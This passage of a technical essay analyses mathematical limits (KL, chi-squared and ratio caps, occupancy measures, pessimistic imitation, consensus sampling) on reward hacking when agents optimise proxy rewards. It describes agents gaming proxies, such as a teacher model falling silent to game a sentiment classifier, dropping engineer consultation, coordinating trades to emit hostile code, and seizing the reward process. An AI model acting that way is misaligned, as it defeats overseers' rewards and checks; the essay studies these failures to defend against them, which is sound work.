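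Reward models do seem to have errors of this kind. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, used six recent reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and language model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but incorrect answers often had a larger variance. If both sets of scores are normal, the highest-scoring incorrect answer catches up with the highest-scoring correct one at roughly

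n = exp( (μ₁ − μ₂)² / (2·(σ₂ − σ₁)²) )

answers, where μ₁ and σ₁ are the mean and standard deviation for correct answers and μ₂ and σ₂ are those for incorrect ones. With a difference of 1 between the means and standard deviations of 1 and 1.3, this happens at about 260 answers. With standard deviations of 1 and 1.1, it takes about 5 × 10^21, so in practice the problem would never appear.

Yano and colleagues found that accuracy sometimes fell as the number of answers grew. Gui and colleagues found such failures rare in public data covering 65 combinations of task and reward model, and all the failures were in code generation. That data had only 32 answers per prompt, which limits how far into the tail it reaches.

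Dependence between the error and the true reward can also make heavy tails more harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of true reward, but a slightly heavier tail where the true reward is lower. Selecting for ever higher proxy scores then drives the expected true reward to minus infinity. Checking the error's mean and variance at each level would not reveal the problem.

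*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption of independence in two further cases. In the first, the true reward and the error are jointly normal, and the true reward has the larger variance. The true reward then keeps rising under selection, whatever the correlation between them. In the second, the true reward is exponential, and a power-law error tends to be large when the true reward is small. Selection then pushes the true reward toward its minimum of zero, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter. At a threshold of 10, the expected true reward is about 0.01 if the error's tail function is 1/x², and about 0.001 if it is 1/x³. Developers who measured only the error's tail would expect the 1/x³ error to be safer.

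## From single actions to whole trajectories

The calculations so far have treated a job or an answer as a single action. But an AI agent usually takes many actions in a row, and each one can change the situation it faces next. Developers can compare the agent with its base policy at each step or over the whole trajectory, meaning the full sequence of situations and actions. A limit that looks strict at each step can still allow a very large difference from the base policy over a trajectory.

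### Small changes that multiply

The probability of a trajectory is the product of the probabilities of the agent's choices and of the environment's responses. The environment responds to an action in the same way whichever policy chose it, so its part cancels, and the density ratio of the trajectory is the product of the ratios at each step:

π(trajectory) / β(trajectory) = r₁ · r₂ · … · r_T

Logarithms turn this product into a sum. The KL divergence of the whole trajectory is therefore the sum of the KL divergences at each step, averaged over the situations that the trained policy reaches. Ratio caps multiply instead. A cap of 1.01 per step becomes

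1.01^1000 ≈ 21,000

over 1,000 steps.

An ordinary change in behaviour can produce a very large density ratio over a whole trajectory. Suppose a maintenance agent runs 1,000 commands in a long job, and before each one the base policy consults an engineer with probability 1 in 101. If training removes this habit, the probability of going ahead without consulting rises from 100/101 to 1, a density ratio of 1.01 per step. The base policy completes a whole job without consulting anyone about once in 21,000 jobs, while the trained agent does so every time. If serious damage happens only on jobs that no engineer looks at, expected damage can rise 21,000-fold. Capping the density ratio for the whole job at 10 would require a cap of about 1.0023 per step, which leaves the agent very little room to improve on the base policy.

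A per-step KL limit fails in the same way. Suppose the base policy wipes the database once in a million steps. An agent allowed 0.1 nats at every step could wipe it with probability 1.2 percent per step, and would almost certainly do so within 1,000 steps. Limiting the whole job to 0.1 nats is much stricter, but the agent can still diverge by the full 0.1 nats at a single step.

### Two games and a million trades

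Taylor illustrated the problem with two games. In each, the agent names a number between 0 and 1 and earns that amount. The base policy picks its numbers uniformly at random. A 12.5 percent quantilizer that plays the games separately picks both numbers from between 0.875 and 1. If it treats the pair as one action, it picks from the best eighth of all pairs, those that add up to at least 1.5.

Suppose that harm occurs only when both numbers are above 0.875. Under the base policy, this happens once in 64 attempts. If the quantilizer chooses each number separately, it happens every time, so the expected harm is 64 times that of the base policy. If the quantilizer chooses both numbers jointly, it happens once in eight attempts, so the expected harm is 8 times that of the base policy, which equals the limit of 1/q set by Taylor's bound.

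Separate play also earns more on average, 1.875 against 1.667, because its overall bound is looser. A joint quantilizer with q = 1/64 has the same 64-fold bound as separate play and earns about 1.882. So choosing whole trajectories earns more under the same bound, though only slightly more in this example.

The bound for a single step does carry over if the costs are additive, meaning that the harm of the pair is the sum of a harm from each game:

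E_π[c(a₁) + c(a₂)] ≤ R·E_β[c(a₁)] + R·E_β[c(a₂)] = R·E_β[c(a₁) + c(a₂)]

If harms add up across steps, a cap of 1.01 per step still limits the total expected harm over 1,000 steps to 1.01 times the base policy's. The argument also works if the total harm is less than the sum of the individual harms, as when an agent wipes a database that it has already wiped. It fails when actions do more harm together than they would separately. It also requires each step to start afresh, whatever the agent did in the previous one.

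Taylor's stock-trading example shows how badly additivity can fail. A trading program buys or sells one share of Google every minute, and its base policy is equivalent to a coin toss. Another computer happens to record each purchase as a 0 and each sale as a 1, and after a million minutes it runs the file as a program. If the trades spell out the code of a hostile AI, the computer starts that AI.

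Every trade had a probability of one half under the base policy, so no step has a density ratio above 2. But coin tosses would produce a particular program of 100,000 bits with a probability of only about 1 in 10^30,103. Concluding from the per-step ratios that the trading program does at most twice the base policy's expected harm requires assuming that harm adds up across steps.

Taylor notes that a program that quantilized each trade independently would not do this, but an agent trained on the outcome of the whole period could have a reason to coordinate its trades. A 0.01-quantilizer that chose the whole sequence at once would write the harmful code at most 100 times as often as coin tosses would, which is still practically never. Taylor left open whether some condition on costs could allow independent quantilization and still rule out the coordinated trades.

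### Where a policy spends its time

Outside such games, an agent's next situation usually depends on what it has just done. An early version of the paper by Laidlaw and colleagues describes an autonomous car on a coastal road beside a cliff. The base policy drives slowly and stays on the road, but the proxy reward is higher for arriving quickly. Making a sharp turn slightly more likely hardly changes the distribution of the car's actions, but it does change where the car ends up, because a car that goes over the cliff can't return to the road.

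The occupancy measure records this. It is the distribution of states and actions that a policy visits:

μ_π(s, a) = (1 − γ) · E_π[ Σₜ γᵗ · 1{sₜ = s and aₜ = a} ]

Here s is a state, such as the car's position, and the term in braces is 1 whenever the policy takes action a in state s. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight, and the factor 1 − γ makes the distribution sum to 1. A policy's expected reward, discounted in the same way, is the average reward over its occupancy measure. A cap on the ratio μ_π/μ_β therefore gives Taylor's bound for every cost that adds up over states and actions, even when early actions affect later states.

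Suppose the base policy drives off the cliff once in a million steps, the trained policy does so once in a thousand, and the discount factor γ is 0.999. The average KL divergence between their actions is 0.003 nats per step. But the base policy spends 0.1 percent of its discounted time at the bottom of the cliff, and the trained policy spends 50 percent. The KL divergence between their occupancy measures is about 2.8 nats, and the largest density ratio is about 500.

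Most of the gap between 0.003 and 2.8 comes from averaging the per-step divergences instead of adding them. Their discounted sum is about 3.0 nats. The KL divergence between occupancy measures cannot exceed this sum, because occupancy measures omit how the agent reached a state, and discarding information cannot increase a divergence.

Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalizing actions and penalizing occupancy are equivalent if the environment is deterministic and only one sequence of actions leads to each state. A language model writing a single answer meets both conditions, because its state is the text so far. An agent that uses tools or holds a conversation often does not.

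The occupancy measure also depends on how developers describe the state. If the trading program's state leaves out its past trades, and the harmful code has as many 1s as 0s, writing that code can produce the same occupancy measure as tossing coins. Including the file in the state makes the two measures differ, but it also makes the number of possible states astronomical.

### A quantilizer for sequences

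Vanessa Kosoy extended quantilization to Markov decision processes, a model of sequential choice in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. Each state has a known reward and an unknown penalty. The penalty is never negative, and its average under the base policy is at most 1. Kosoy looks for the policy with the highest guaranteed value of the reward minus η times the penalty, where η sets the penalty's weight.

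Kosoy proved that this policy maximizes

E_{μ_π}[U] − η · exp( D∞(μ_π‖μ_β) )

where μ counts states only. The exponential of the max-divergence is simply the largest density ratio, so the formula subtracts η for every multiple by which the policy has increased its time in some state. The proof uses the same spike as Taylor's converse, since the worst possible penalty falls entirely on the state whose share of time has grown by the largest factor. If η is the average amount by which the proxy overstates the true reward under the base policy, then the formula gives a lower bound on the policy's true reward. In the cliff example, an η of only 0.01 would take away about 5 units of reward.

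Kosoy's policy cannot be described as simply as an ordinary quantilizer, because a policy must pass through some states to reach others and so cannot assign probabilities to states freely. The best policy may have to choose at random, as a quantilizer does. With the usual discounting, it does not need to remember earlier states, and linear programming can find it in polynomial time. That assumes a finite environment with known rules, which the developers of a general-purpose agent do not have.

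### Correlated proxies

Laidlaw and colleagues bound the true reward using a chi-squared divergence between occupancy measures instead of the largest ratio. They assume that the proxy reward U and the true reward V are correlated under the base policy. Write J(π, U) for the average of U over π's occupancy measure, and σ_U and σ_V for the standard deviations of the two rewards under the base policy. U is an r-correlated proxy if

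E_{μ_β}[ (U − J(β, U))/σ_U · (V − J(β, V))/σ_V ] = r, with r > 0

Reward hacking, in their definition, occurs when a policy optimized for such a proxy gets less true reward than the base policy.

Their theorem applies to any policy π that never visits a state-action pair which the base policy never visits:

( J(π, V) − J(β, V) )/σ_V ≥ (1/r) · [ ( J(π, U) − J(β, U) )/σ_U − √( (1 − r²) · χ²(μ_π‖μ_β) ) ]

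The left side is the gain in true reward, measured in standard deviations. The brackets contain the gain in proxy reward, also in standard deviations, minus an amount that grows with the distance from the base policy. This amount is zero when the proxy and true rewards are perfectly correlated. The proof standardizes both rewards, subtracts r times the true reward from the proxy, and applies the earlier chi-squared bound to the difference, which has variance 1 − r².

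For a single choice with normally distributed proxy scores, a 0.1-quantilizer gains 1.755 standard deviations of proxy reward and has a chi-squared divergence of 9. With r at 0.9, the guaranteed gain in true reward is

(1.755 − √(0.19 × 9)) / 0.9 = 0.50 standard deviations

When r is 0.8, the result is −0.06, so the theorem no longer guarantees any improvement. A learned reward model can meet the stricter requirement. If its mean squared error on the base policy's behaviour is at most 10 percent of the true reward's variance, the correlation is at least 0.9.

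Laidlaw and colleagues prove that no penalty on the average f-divergence between action distributions at each step can give a similar guarantee, however the penalty is scaled. In their counterexample, the base policy has a small probability at each step of permanently leaving a good state for a bad one that scores higher on the proxy. Doubling that probability barely changes the action distribution, but over a long horizon it raises the bad state's share of the time spent in these two states from a half to about two-thirds.

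### Five environments

The same team tested the penalties on five tasks in which optimizing the proxy reward is known to go wrong:

- In traffic control, the proxy is the average speed of all cars and the true reward is a short commute. A car that stops on the on-ramp lets the highway traffic flow freely and traps everyone behind it.
- In pandemic control, the proxy leaves out the political cost of lockdowns.
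- In glucose control, the proxy favours spending less on insulin, and the true reward measures the patient's health.
- In the chatbot task, a small reward model supplies the proxy and a much larger one stands in for the true reward.
- In a grid world, a robot should water tomatoes, but standing in a sprinkler makes every tomato look watered.

They trained policies with a KL or chi-squared penalty on either the actions at each step or the occupancy measure. The table gives the median true reward (higher is better) over five training runs at the best penalty strength. Rewards for traffic and glucose are in thousands.

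| Penalty | Traffic | Pandemic | Glucose | Chatbot | Tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actions, KL | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Actions, chi-squared | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| States, KL | −1.34 | −10.24 | −58.4 | – | 7.07 |
| States, chi-squared | −2.18 | −10.68 | −54.7 | – | 9.07 |
| States and actions, KL | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | – | 6.86 |
| States and actions, chi-squared | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | – | 9.17 |
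| None | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |

Penalizing occupancy instead of actions mattered more than switching from KL to chi-squared. In glucose control, replacing the KL penalty on actions with one on states and actions raised the true reward from −73.4 to −48.9, and changing to chi-squared added only 1.3. In the pandemic task, a KL penalty on states gave the best result. Penalties on actions did essentially no better than the base policy in either task. Chi-squared made a large difference only in the tomato task, and only when applied to occupancy. When applied to actions, chi-squared was slightly worse than KL in three of the four non-chatbot tasks.

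For the chatbot, where occupancy makes no difference, the chi-squared penalty gave steadier results than the KL penalty. An AI judge compared the trained models' answers with the base model's. Models trained with the chi-squared penalty won between 52 and 54 percent of comparisons in all five runs. With the KL penalty, the median was similar, but the model from one run won only 12 percent.

These figures make every penalty look better than it would in practice, because the researchers chose each penalty's strength by looking at the true reward, which developers cannot observe. The runs trained directly on the true reward were not a reliable upper limit, since in the tomato task they scored 8.54, less than the best penalized policy.

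### Estimating the ratios

Developers generally cannot compute an occupancy measure exactly. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network, called a discriminator, to tell the two policies' states and actions apart, and its output estimates the logarithm of the density ratio. Large estimates made training unstable, so the researchers limited how much the discriminator could change the reward and ignored the highest and lowest 1 percent of estimates when calculating the chi-squared divergence.

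Discarding the highest ratios could hide the changes that a ratio cap should catch. If an agent wiped the database on 0.5 percent of jobs, discarding the top 1 percent could remove every wipe from the estimate.

In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) found a related weakness when they replicated the method. Its policies still visited states and actions that the base policy never visits, which should be impossible under the theorem. They traced this to an undertrained discriminator. Training it for longer greatly reduced those visits and improved worst-case results. They detected no such visits in the pandemic and glucose tasks, but they caution that the discriminator may have missed rare events.

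Liu and colleagues also prove that the average error of the estimated ratio shrinks with about the fourth root of the number of samples, so halving it takes roughly 16 times as many. That average is taken over the base policy's behaviour, so it can be small even when the errors on rare actions are large. A discriminator that missed a 5,000-fold increase in the probability of a one-in-a-million action would add only 0.005 to it.

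### What the correlation leaves out

A correlation describes the base policy's usual behaviour. Suppose the maintenance agent's proxy and true rewards agree exactly, with a standard deviation of 1, on every job except a database wipe, which the proxy scores as average. The wipe raises the true reward's standard deviation to about 1,000 and lowers the correlation to about 0.001. But a company that checked 10,000 jobs would almost certainly see no wipe, and so would measure a perfect correlation.

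The theorem still holds in this example, but the company would put the wrong number into it. The company would also underestimate the possible loss, because the guarantee is measured in standard deviations of the true reward, and 0.1 standard deviations here is 100 units of harm per job.

The correlation r also doesn't depend on states that the base policy never reaches, so the proxy and the true reward can differ there by any amount. Both rewards are defined on single states and actions, so harm that depends on a whole sequence, like the coded stock trades, affects r only if the state includes the relevant history.

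Liu and colleagues tried to get more out of the same assumption by training against the worst true reward that is consistent with a given r. On the standard scale, any such reward equals r times the proxy plus √(1 − r²) times some component uncorrelated with the proxy. The worst choice of that component leaves a gain of

r·g − √(1 − r²) · √( χ²(μ_π‖μ_β) − g² )

where g is the gain in proxy reward in standard deviations. For the 0.1-quantilizer with r at 0.9, this comes to 0.52, slightly better than 0.50. But a little algebra shows that both bounds are positive under the same condition, g > √(1 − r²)·√χ². The newer bound therefore cannot certify an improvement over the base policy where the older one fails.

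That condition is demanding, because √χ² is the largest proxy gain that a given divergence allows. Liu and colleagues had no principled way to choose r and used values from 0.3 in the traffic task to 0.9 in the glucose task. At 0.3, a policy would need more than 95 percent of the largest possible gain before either bound guaranteed anything. Their policies achieved better worst-case rewards than the original method, as expected from training on that measure, and stayed competitive on the true reward.

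### When the best policy is far away

Any penalty on distance from the base policy has trouble if the best policy is as far away as the policies that exploit the proxy. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, tested for this in four grid worlds. In each world, they trained a safe base policy, a policy that exploited the proxy, and a policy on the true reward. They checked whether any penalty strength would rank the true-reward policy above the other two.

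They did this for ten training runs per grid world, with KL and chi-squared penalties on occupancy and two ways of adding randomness to the policies. A suitable penalty strength existed in only 42 of the 160 cases, 23 with chi-squared and 19 with KL. In a grid world where flipping a switch makes worthless rocks score ten times as much as diamonds, none of the 40 cases had one.

The test is strict, because a penalty could fail it and still lead to a fourth policy that improves on the base. The choice of base policy may also explain part of the contrast with the earlier tomato result. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a policy on the true reward and then replaced 10 percent of its actions with random ones, so their base policy was already close to the behaviour they wanted.

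## When the base policy only imitates a trusted policy

The limits so far bound a policy's harm relative to the base policy, so they reassure developers only if they know that the base policy does little harm. A language model's base policy is trained to imitate text that people wrote or work that people did, so any reason to trust it comes from those people. Their behaviour is the trusted policy, τ. Developers only need to trust that τ avoids the particular outcomes they fear.

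### Close to the imitator, far from the people

Suppose a company's engineers never wipe the customer database. A model trained to imitate them does so once in a million jobs, and reinforcement learning happens to leave that model unchanged. Then

KL(π‖β) = 0

KL(τ‖β) = −ln(0.999999) ≈ 0.000001 nats

KL(π‖τ) = ∞

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, uses an example of this kind in a two-line proof. For any small ε, let the trusted policy never take some action, and let the base policy and the trained policy both take it with probability ε/2. Then KL(trusted‖base) and KL(trained‖base) are at most ε, but KL(trained‖trusted) is infinite.

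This agent still wipes the database only once in a million jobs, even though its divergence is infinite. It becomes dangerous when training exploits the imitator's mistake. If the engineers wipe the database once in a billion jobs and the imitator once in a million, a policy within 0.1 nats of the imitator can wipe it on 1.2 percent of jobs. That is 12 million times as often as the engineers, although the policy's KL divergence from them is only 0.18 nats.

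Imitation training does little to prevent such mistakes. It rewards a model for giving high probability to what people did, which amounts to minimizing KL(τ‖β). As noted earlier, this divergence rises by only 0.01 nats if the model puts 1 percent of its probability on things people never do. The coverage results of Chen and colleagues concern the same direction. They show when next-token training gives enough probability to the answers in the data, but they don't address whether it gives little enough to everything else.

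Max-divergence behaves better, because density ratios multiply:

π(a)/τ(a) = π(a)/β(a) · β(a)/τ(a)

Taking the largest value of each factor gives a triangle inequality,

D∞(π‖τ) ≤ D∞(π‖β) + D∞(β‖τ)

If the policy takes any action at most R times as often as the base policy, and the base policy takes it at most S times as often as the people it imitates, then the policy's expected cost is at most R·S times theirs. In the example, S is at least 1,000, so a 0.1-quantilizer built on the imitator (R = 10) could wipe the database 10,000 times as often as the engineers. If the engineers never wipe the database but the imitator sometimes does, no finite S exists and the bound gives no protection.

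More data lowers the imitator's excess probability but does not remove it. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple Bayesian estimate, gives an event that has not occurred in n trials a probability of 1/(n + 2) on the next trial. If an imitator follows this rule and is trained on a million jobs that engineers completed without a wipe, it still assigns a probability of about one in a million to a wipe on the next job.

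*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proves a related result for language models. It assumes that the training text contains no false statements, so the trusted policy gives every falsehood a probability of zero. A model fitted to that text will still produce falsehoods if it is calibrated in a weak sense, which ordinary training encourages, and if some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern it could learn. If 20 percent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the model should get at least about 20 percent of birthdays wrong. It could avoid these errors by answering "I don't know", but it would then fit the text less well. Wrong birthdays are not catastrophes, but the result shows that error-free examples and successful training are not enough to give the base policy a ratio cap relative to the people it imitates.

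### A theorem about unprecedented situations

The main theorem of *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* concerns an idealized imitator. Trusted people chose the first k actions in a single endless sequence of actions and observations. The imitator uses every computable model of how those people behave. Each model starts with a weight of 2^(−length), where length is the number of bits in its program, and gains or loses weight according to how well it predicts the people's actions. The imitator's prediction is the weighted average of the models' predictions. This method, called Solomonoff induction, formalizes the preference for simple explanations.

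Let E be an event that has never happened before and happens now, U the utility function that the agent maximizes, and v any value below the highest expected utility the agent could reach. The expectation uses a similar mixture of models to predict the environment. Write K(·) for the length of the shortest program that computes something. The theorem provides a policy π whose expected utility exceeds v and for which

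KL(π‖β) ≤ Δ · ln 2, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·β(history)) + d

Here β is the imitator and d is a constant. (The paper prints Δ divided by ln 2, which is also a valid bound but about twice as large as the proof requires.)

The proof pairs each model of the people with a modified copy. The copy makes the same predictions until E happens, then searches for a policy worth more than v and predicts that the people will follow it. Writing this switch into the program takes at most Δ extra bits, so the copy starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight. Nothing the people did before E can separate the two, because they predicted exactly the same actions. When E happens, the copies together still hold at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the total weight, and therefore

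β(actions) ≥ 2^(−Δ) · π(actions)

for every sequence of actions. Taking logarithms gives the theorem.

The number k does not appear in the bound, so extra training data help only because more of the simple events have already happened and the next unprecedented one takes longer to describe. The length of that description grows very slowly, because reaching a particular time step counts as an event, and some very large numbers, such as a trillion, have short descriptions. The paper proves that the complexity of the simplest event still to come eventually grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. A patient agent can copy the imitator until such an event occurs, which adds no KL divergence, and use its whole KL budget afterwards.

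The last inequality in the proof is a ratio cap with R = 2^Δ, so a max-divergence limit of Δ·ln 2 nats or more doesn't exclude the policy either. Tighter limits on KL and max-divergence have very different effects. Suppose Δ is 200 bits and the imitator gives the reward-maximizing behaviour only the guaranteed minimum probability of 2^(−200). A KL limit of 0.1 nats would still let a policy switch to that behaviour with a probability of about 1 in 1,300, while a ratio cap of 10 would keep the probability below 1 in 10^59.

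### What the theorem assumes

No real system performs Solomonoff induction, which is uncomputable. The four researchers defend it as a model of extremely careful and open-minded reasoning, and they note that self-driving cars keep meeting new road conditions despite enormous datasets. This analogy supports the claim that new situations will always arise more than it supports the claim that a neural network assigns some probability to a hidden switch to reward maximization.

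The theorem also doesn't give a value for the KL divergence of any actual model. The paper describes d as small because it covers a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements. But program lengths depend on the programming language, and 20 nats allows only 29 bits of program, less than four typed characters. The term K(v·β(history)) may also be large, although choosing v well can help keep it small.

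The theorem matters for safety only if near-maximal reward is dangerous. In the paper's scenario, an agent could secure the highest reward permanently by taking control of the process that delivers it, and is capable enough to discover this. Even then, the theorem shows only that a policy with near-maximal reward exists near the imitator, not that a training run will find it.

### The teacher who stopped talking

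In 2024 the same researchers looked for a milder version of the effect in a real language model. Their base policy was Mixtral-8x7B, an open model then close to the state of the art. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and an unmodified copy of Mixtral played the student. A small sentiment classifier scored how positive each of the student's replies was, from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. Each episode ended at 256 tokens.

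The researchers first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. Once the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the penalty no longer restrained it, and with a stronger penalty the agent never learned anything. So they built a policy that could not exceed a set KL budget for the whole conversation, and trained versions with budgets of 10 and 20 nats. They kept three runs at each budget, after discarding a fourth 10-nat run that earned much less reward.

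With a KL budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Shorter turns left room for more replies, which increased the total reward, and the teacher switched from double to single spacing to fit in more. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns. Once a transcript contained several silences, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so continuing added almost no divergence. Agents with a budget of 10 nats moved towards the same behaviour, but the budget was too small to make it reliable.

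OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 20-nat agent | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| Base model and 10-nat agent | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| 10-nat and 20-nat agents | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

Doubling the length of the conversation while keeping the total KL budget fixed halved the average KL divergence per token. Yet empty replies remained about as frequent for the 10-nat agents and became more frequent for the 20-nat agents. Behaviour can therefore change more thoroughly even when the KL divergence per token is low, and the paper advises developers to watch the total KL divergence.

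Whether the agents were further from human teachers than from Mixtral is harder to establish, because nobody measured the human distribution. The paper relies on a plausibility argument. If a policy always behaves in some way, and people behave that way in less than one in e^10 (about 22,000) conversations, then its KL divergence from them is above 10 nats. Human teachers surely fall silent like this less often than that. This reasoning holds for an agent that is silent nearly every time. If an agent fell silent in only half of its conversations, people would have to do so in less than one in about 2 billion for the same conclusion to follow.

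The experiment shows that, with a large model, a simple habit unlike a teacher's can add little KL divergence. It doesn't test the part of the theory in which behaviour is simple because it maximizes reward, since, as the paper acknowledges, silence is simple for other reasons.

### Rare outcomes at 10 and 20 nats

The paper's remark that KL regularization keeps very bad, unlikely outcomes very unlikely was already doubtful at 0.1 nats, and it is even more doubtful at these budgets. At 10 nats, a policy can raise the probability of a one-in-a-million outcome to 76 percent and that of a one-in-a-billion outcome to 52 percent. At 20 nats, it can make any outcome certain if the base policy produces it at least once in 485 million attempts.

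True zeros in the base policy offer little protection here, because a Bayesian imitator keeps some probability for everything it has not ruled out.

### An imitator that never overestimates

The paper's remedy is to change the reference policy. It borrows an imitator from Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, which also weighs many models of the people but does not average them. It ranks the models by weight and keeps each one whose weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those above it. For each action, it then uses the lowest probability that any of the remaining models gives:

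β_α(a) = min ν(a), over the models ν that it keeps

Suppose three models remain. The first gives a probability of 0.20 to deleting old logs, 0.30 to restarting services and 0.50 to doing nothing. The second gives the same actions 0.25, 0.30 and 0.45, and the third gives them 0.20, 0.35 and 0.45. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any model gives it. These are 0.20, 0.30 and 0.45, which add up to 0.95. On the other 5 percent of jobs, the imitator asks an engineer to choose.

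If the correct model of the engineers is among those kept, the minimum cannot exceed its probability, so β_α(a) ≤ τ(a) for every action. A ratio cap then carries over directly:

π(a) ≤ R·β_α(a) ≤ R·τ(a)

This gives Taylor's bound relative to the engineers, with no unknown factor S. A limit on KL divergence from β_α also limits KL divergence from the engineers' policy τ, since KL(π‖τ) is at most KL(π‖β_α). Anything the engineers would never do has probability zero under β_α, so a policy with finite KL divergence from β_α never does it either.

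Pessimistic imitation corrects the reference policy, but KL divergence still constrains rare actions weakly. Suppose the engineers wipe the database once in a billion jobs, an ordinary imitator does so once in a million, and a pessimistic imitator matches the engineers' rate. The highest probabilities of a wipe are then as follows.

| Limit on the trained policy | Relative to the ordinary imitator | Relative to the pessimistic imitator |
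|---|---|---|
| KL divergence of 0.1 nats | 1.2% | 0.68% |
| Max-divergence of 0.1 nats | 1.1 in a million | 1.1 in a billion |

A thousandfold improvement in the reference policy reduces the risk a thousandfold under a ratio cap, but by less than half under a KL limit.

### What pessimism costs

The agent cannot always act without help. When the minimums add up to 0.95, a policy that never asks for help needs a ratio cap of at least 1/0.95, or about 1.05, and has a KL divergence from β_α of at least 0.05 nats. In an unfamiliar situation, there may be no action to which every model gives positive probability, so every action has an infinite ratio. If the agent asks for help with probability θ and an engineer takes over, their combined policy has a density ratio of at most R + θ.

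These factors multiply over a long run, like the earlier per-step caps. Even with R = 1, asking for help on 5 percent of steps gives a combined cap of 1.05^1000, or about 10^21, over 1,000 steps. Cohen and colleagues prove a separate bound for whole histories, which keeps events unlikely if the people would almost never cause them. This bound is extremely weak in practice. With two possible actions, 1,000 steps, a starting weight of 1 percent on the correct model and α = 0.0001, it is informative only for events rarer than about e^(−17,000,000).

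The guarantee also requires the correct model to be on the list from the start, which is unrealistic for human behaviour. If the model begins with weight w, the probability that the imitator ever drops it is at most α/w. Designers must therefore set α well below a weight that they can only guess. A small α keeps more models in play, and so produces more disagreement. The proven limit on requests for help is

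E[ Σₜ θₜ³ ] ≤ |A| · (24/w + 12) / α³

where |A| is the number of possible actions. With the settings above, the right side is 4.8 × 10^15, enough to permit a request at every step for longer than any project will last. The probability of asking does tend to zero, but the total number of requests can still be infinite.

In a small simulation, the imitator did much better than the bound suggests. Cohen and colleagues simulated a travel agent who chooses restaurant features for three demanding clients, and gave the imitator about half a million possible models of the agent's judgement. Each run had 32,768 steps, about 12,300 of which called for a recommendation. The imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, and no client left in any of the 20 runs. But the correct model was among the candidates, and each model was just 12 numbers with three possible values each.

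Nobody had a workable version for large language models when *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* appeared at a conference in July 2025. The paper mentions ensembles of models as a possible step, but doesn't endorse them where a catastrophe is possible unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant hypothesis.

### Replies and related methods

Some commenters on the LessWrong post about *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objected to using imitation as a standard at all. One wrote that the plan seems to work until someone wants an AI to do what people cannot. Another answered that if rewards can be extrapolated to a new situation, normal behaviour probably can be too. The reply was that rewards can be extrapolated further, because a person can sensibly reward a cure for malaria even if no person would have taken some of the steps towards it. This seems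 right, and it is a real limitation of imitation. The paper claims only "decently-superhuman performance".

An imitator may be much safer on its own than as the base policy for reinforcement learning. An imitator that gives a disastrous plan a probability of one in a billion will almost never carry it out, but reinforcement learning can make that plan much more likely. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025) rejects six arguments that an advanced system trained only to imitate humans would threaten humanity with extinction.

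*Safety cases for Pessimism*, a later post, applies the same idea to an agent's beliefs about the world. From the world models that fit the data nearly as well as the best one, an adversary picks one in which the agent earns little reward. The agent then trains inside that model. If the adversary can find a plausible disaster for every action, the agent cannot act. The post suggests being pessimistic only about chosen questions, such as whether a statement is a lie.

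A method that runs on existing models comes from Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*. It takes k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. In each round it draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities for that answer) / (average of all k probabilities)

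If no answer is accepted after R rounds, the method gives no answer. In each round, it outputs a given answer with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities that the models assign to that answer. This cannot exceed the average over the s safe models. Over R rounds, the probability that the method gives any particular answer is therefore at most R times the safe models' average probability, which is a ratio cap.

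In a test with 30 image prompts, one of three sources hid a credit card number in its pictures. The method never returned such a picture, and its refusals fell from 37 percent with one round to none with four. The test was easy because that source gave its own picture a probability of 1 and all others zero. Long texts are harder because even safe models may give the same text very different probabilities, in which case the method almost always refuses. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) avoids refusals by returning one of the rejected answers that came closest to acceptance, so the system answers in cases where a pessimistic imitator would ask for help.

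Consensus also fails if the models share a flaw. Models trained on much the same human text may all assign some probability to the same behaviour that no person would show, and then none of them is a safe reference.

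## Which sampling and training methods enforce a cap

A ratio cap is easy to enforce on a system that only picks among samples from the base policy. Suppose it draws N actions and returns one of them. It can return an action a only if a turns up among the draws, and the expected number of times that happens is N·β(a), so

π(a) ≤ N·β(a)

Best-of-N sampling draws N outputs from the base model and keeps one, so no output can become more than N times as likely as it was under the base model. This cap holds whatever rule picks the output and however wrong the scores are. If the number of draws varies, the average number replaces N, as long as the decision to stop depends only on the draws so far. Reinforcement learning has no such cap because it changes the model's probabilities directly.

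### Rejection sampling

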